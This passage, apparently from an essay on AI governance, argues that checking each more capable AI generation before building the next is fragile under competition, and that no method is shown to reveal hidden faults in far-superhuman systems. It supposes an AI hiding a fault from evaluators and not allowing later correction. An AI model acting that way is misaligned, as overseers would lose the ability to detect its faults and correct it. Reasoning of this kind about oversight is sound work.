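This middle position is stable only if developers wait for each check before building the next generation and the checks stay reliable as systems become more capable. Competition gives developers a reason not to wait. A law could require them to, but it could not ensure that the checks remain reliable. People may be able to check a system slightly more capable than the last one by using records, outside evaluators and help from models they have already tested, but nobody has shown that any of these would reveal a hidden fault in a system far beyond human ability. Until someone does, a developer that builds such a system and promises to correct it later is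 assuming that the system will allow the correction.
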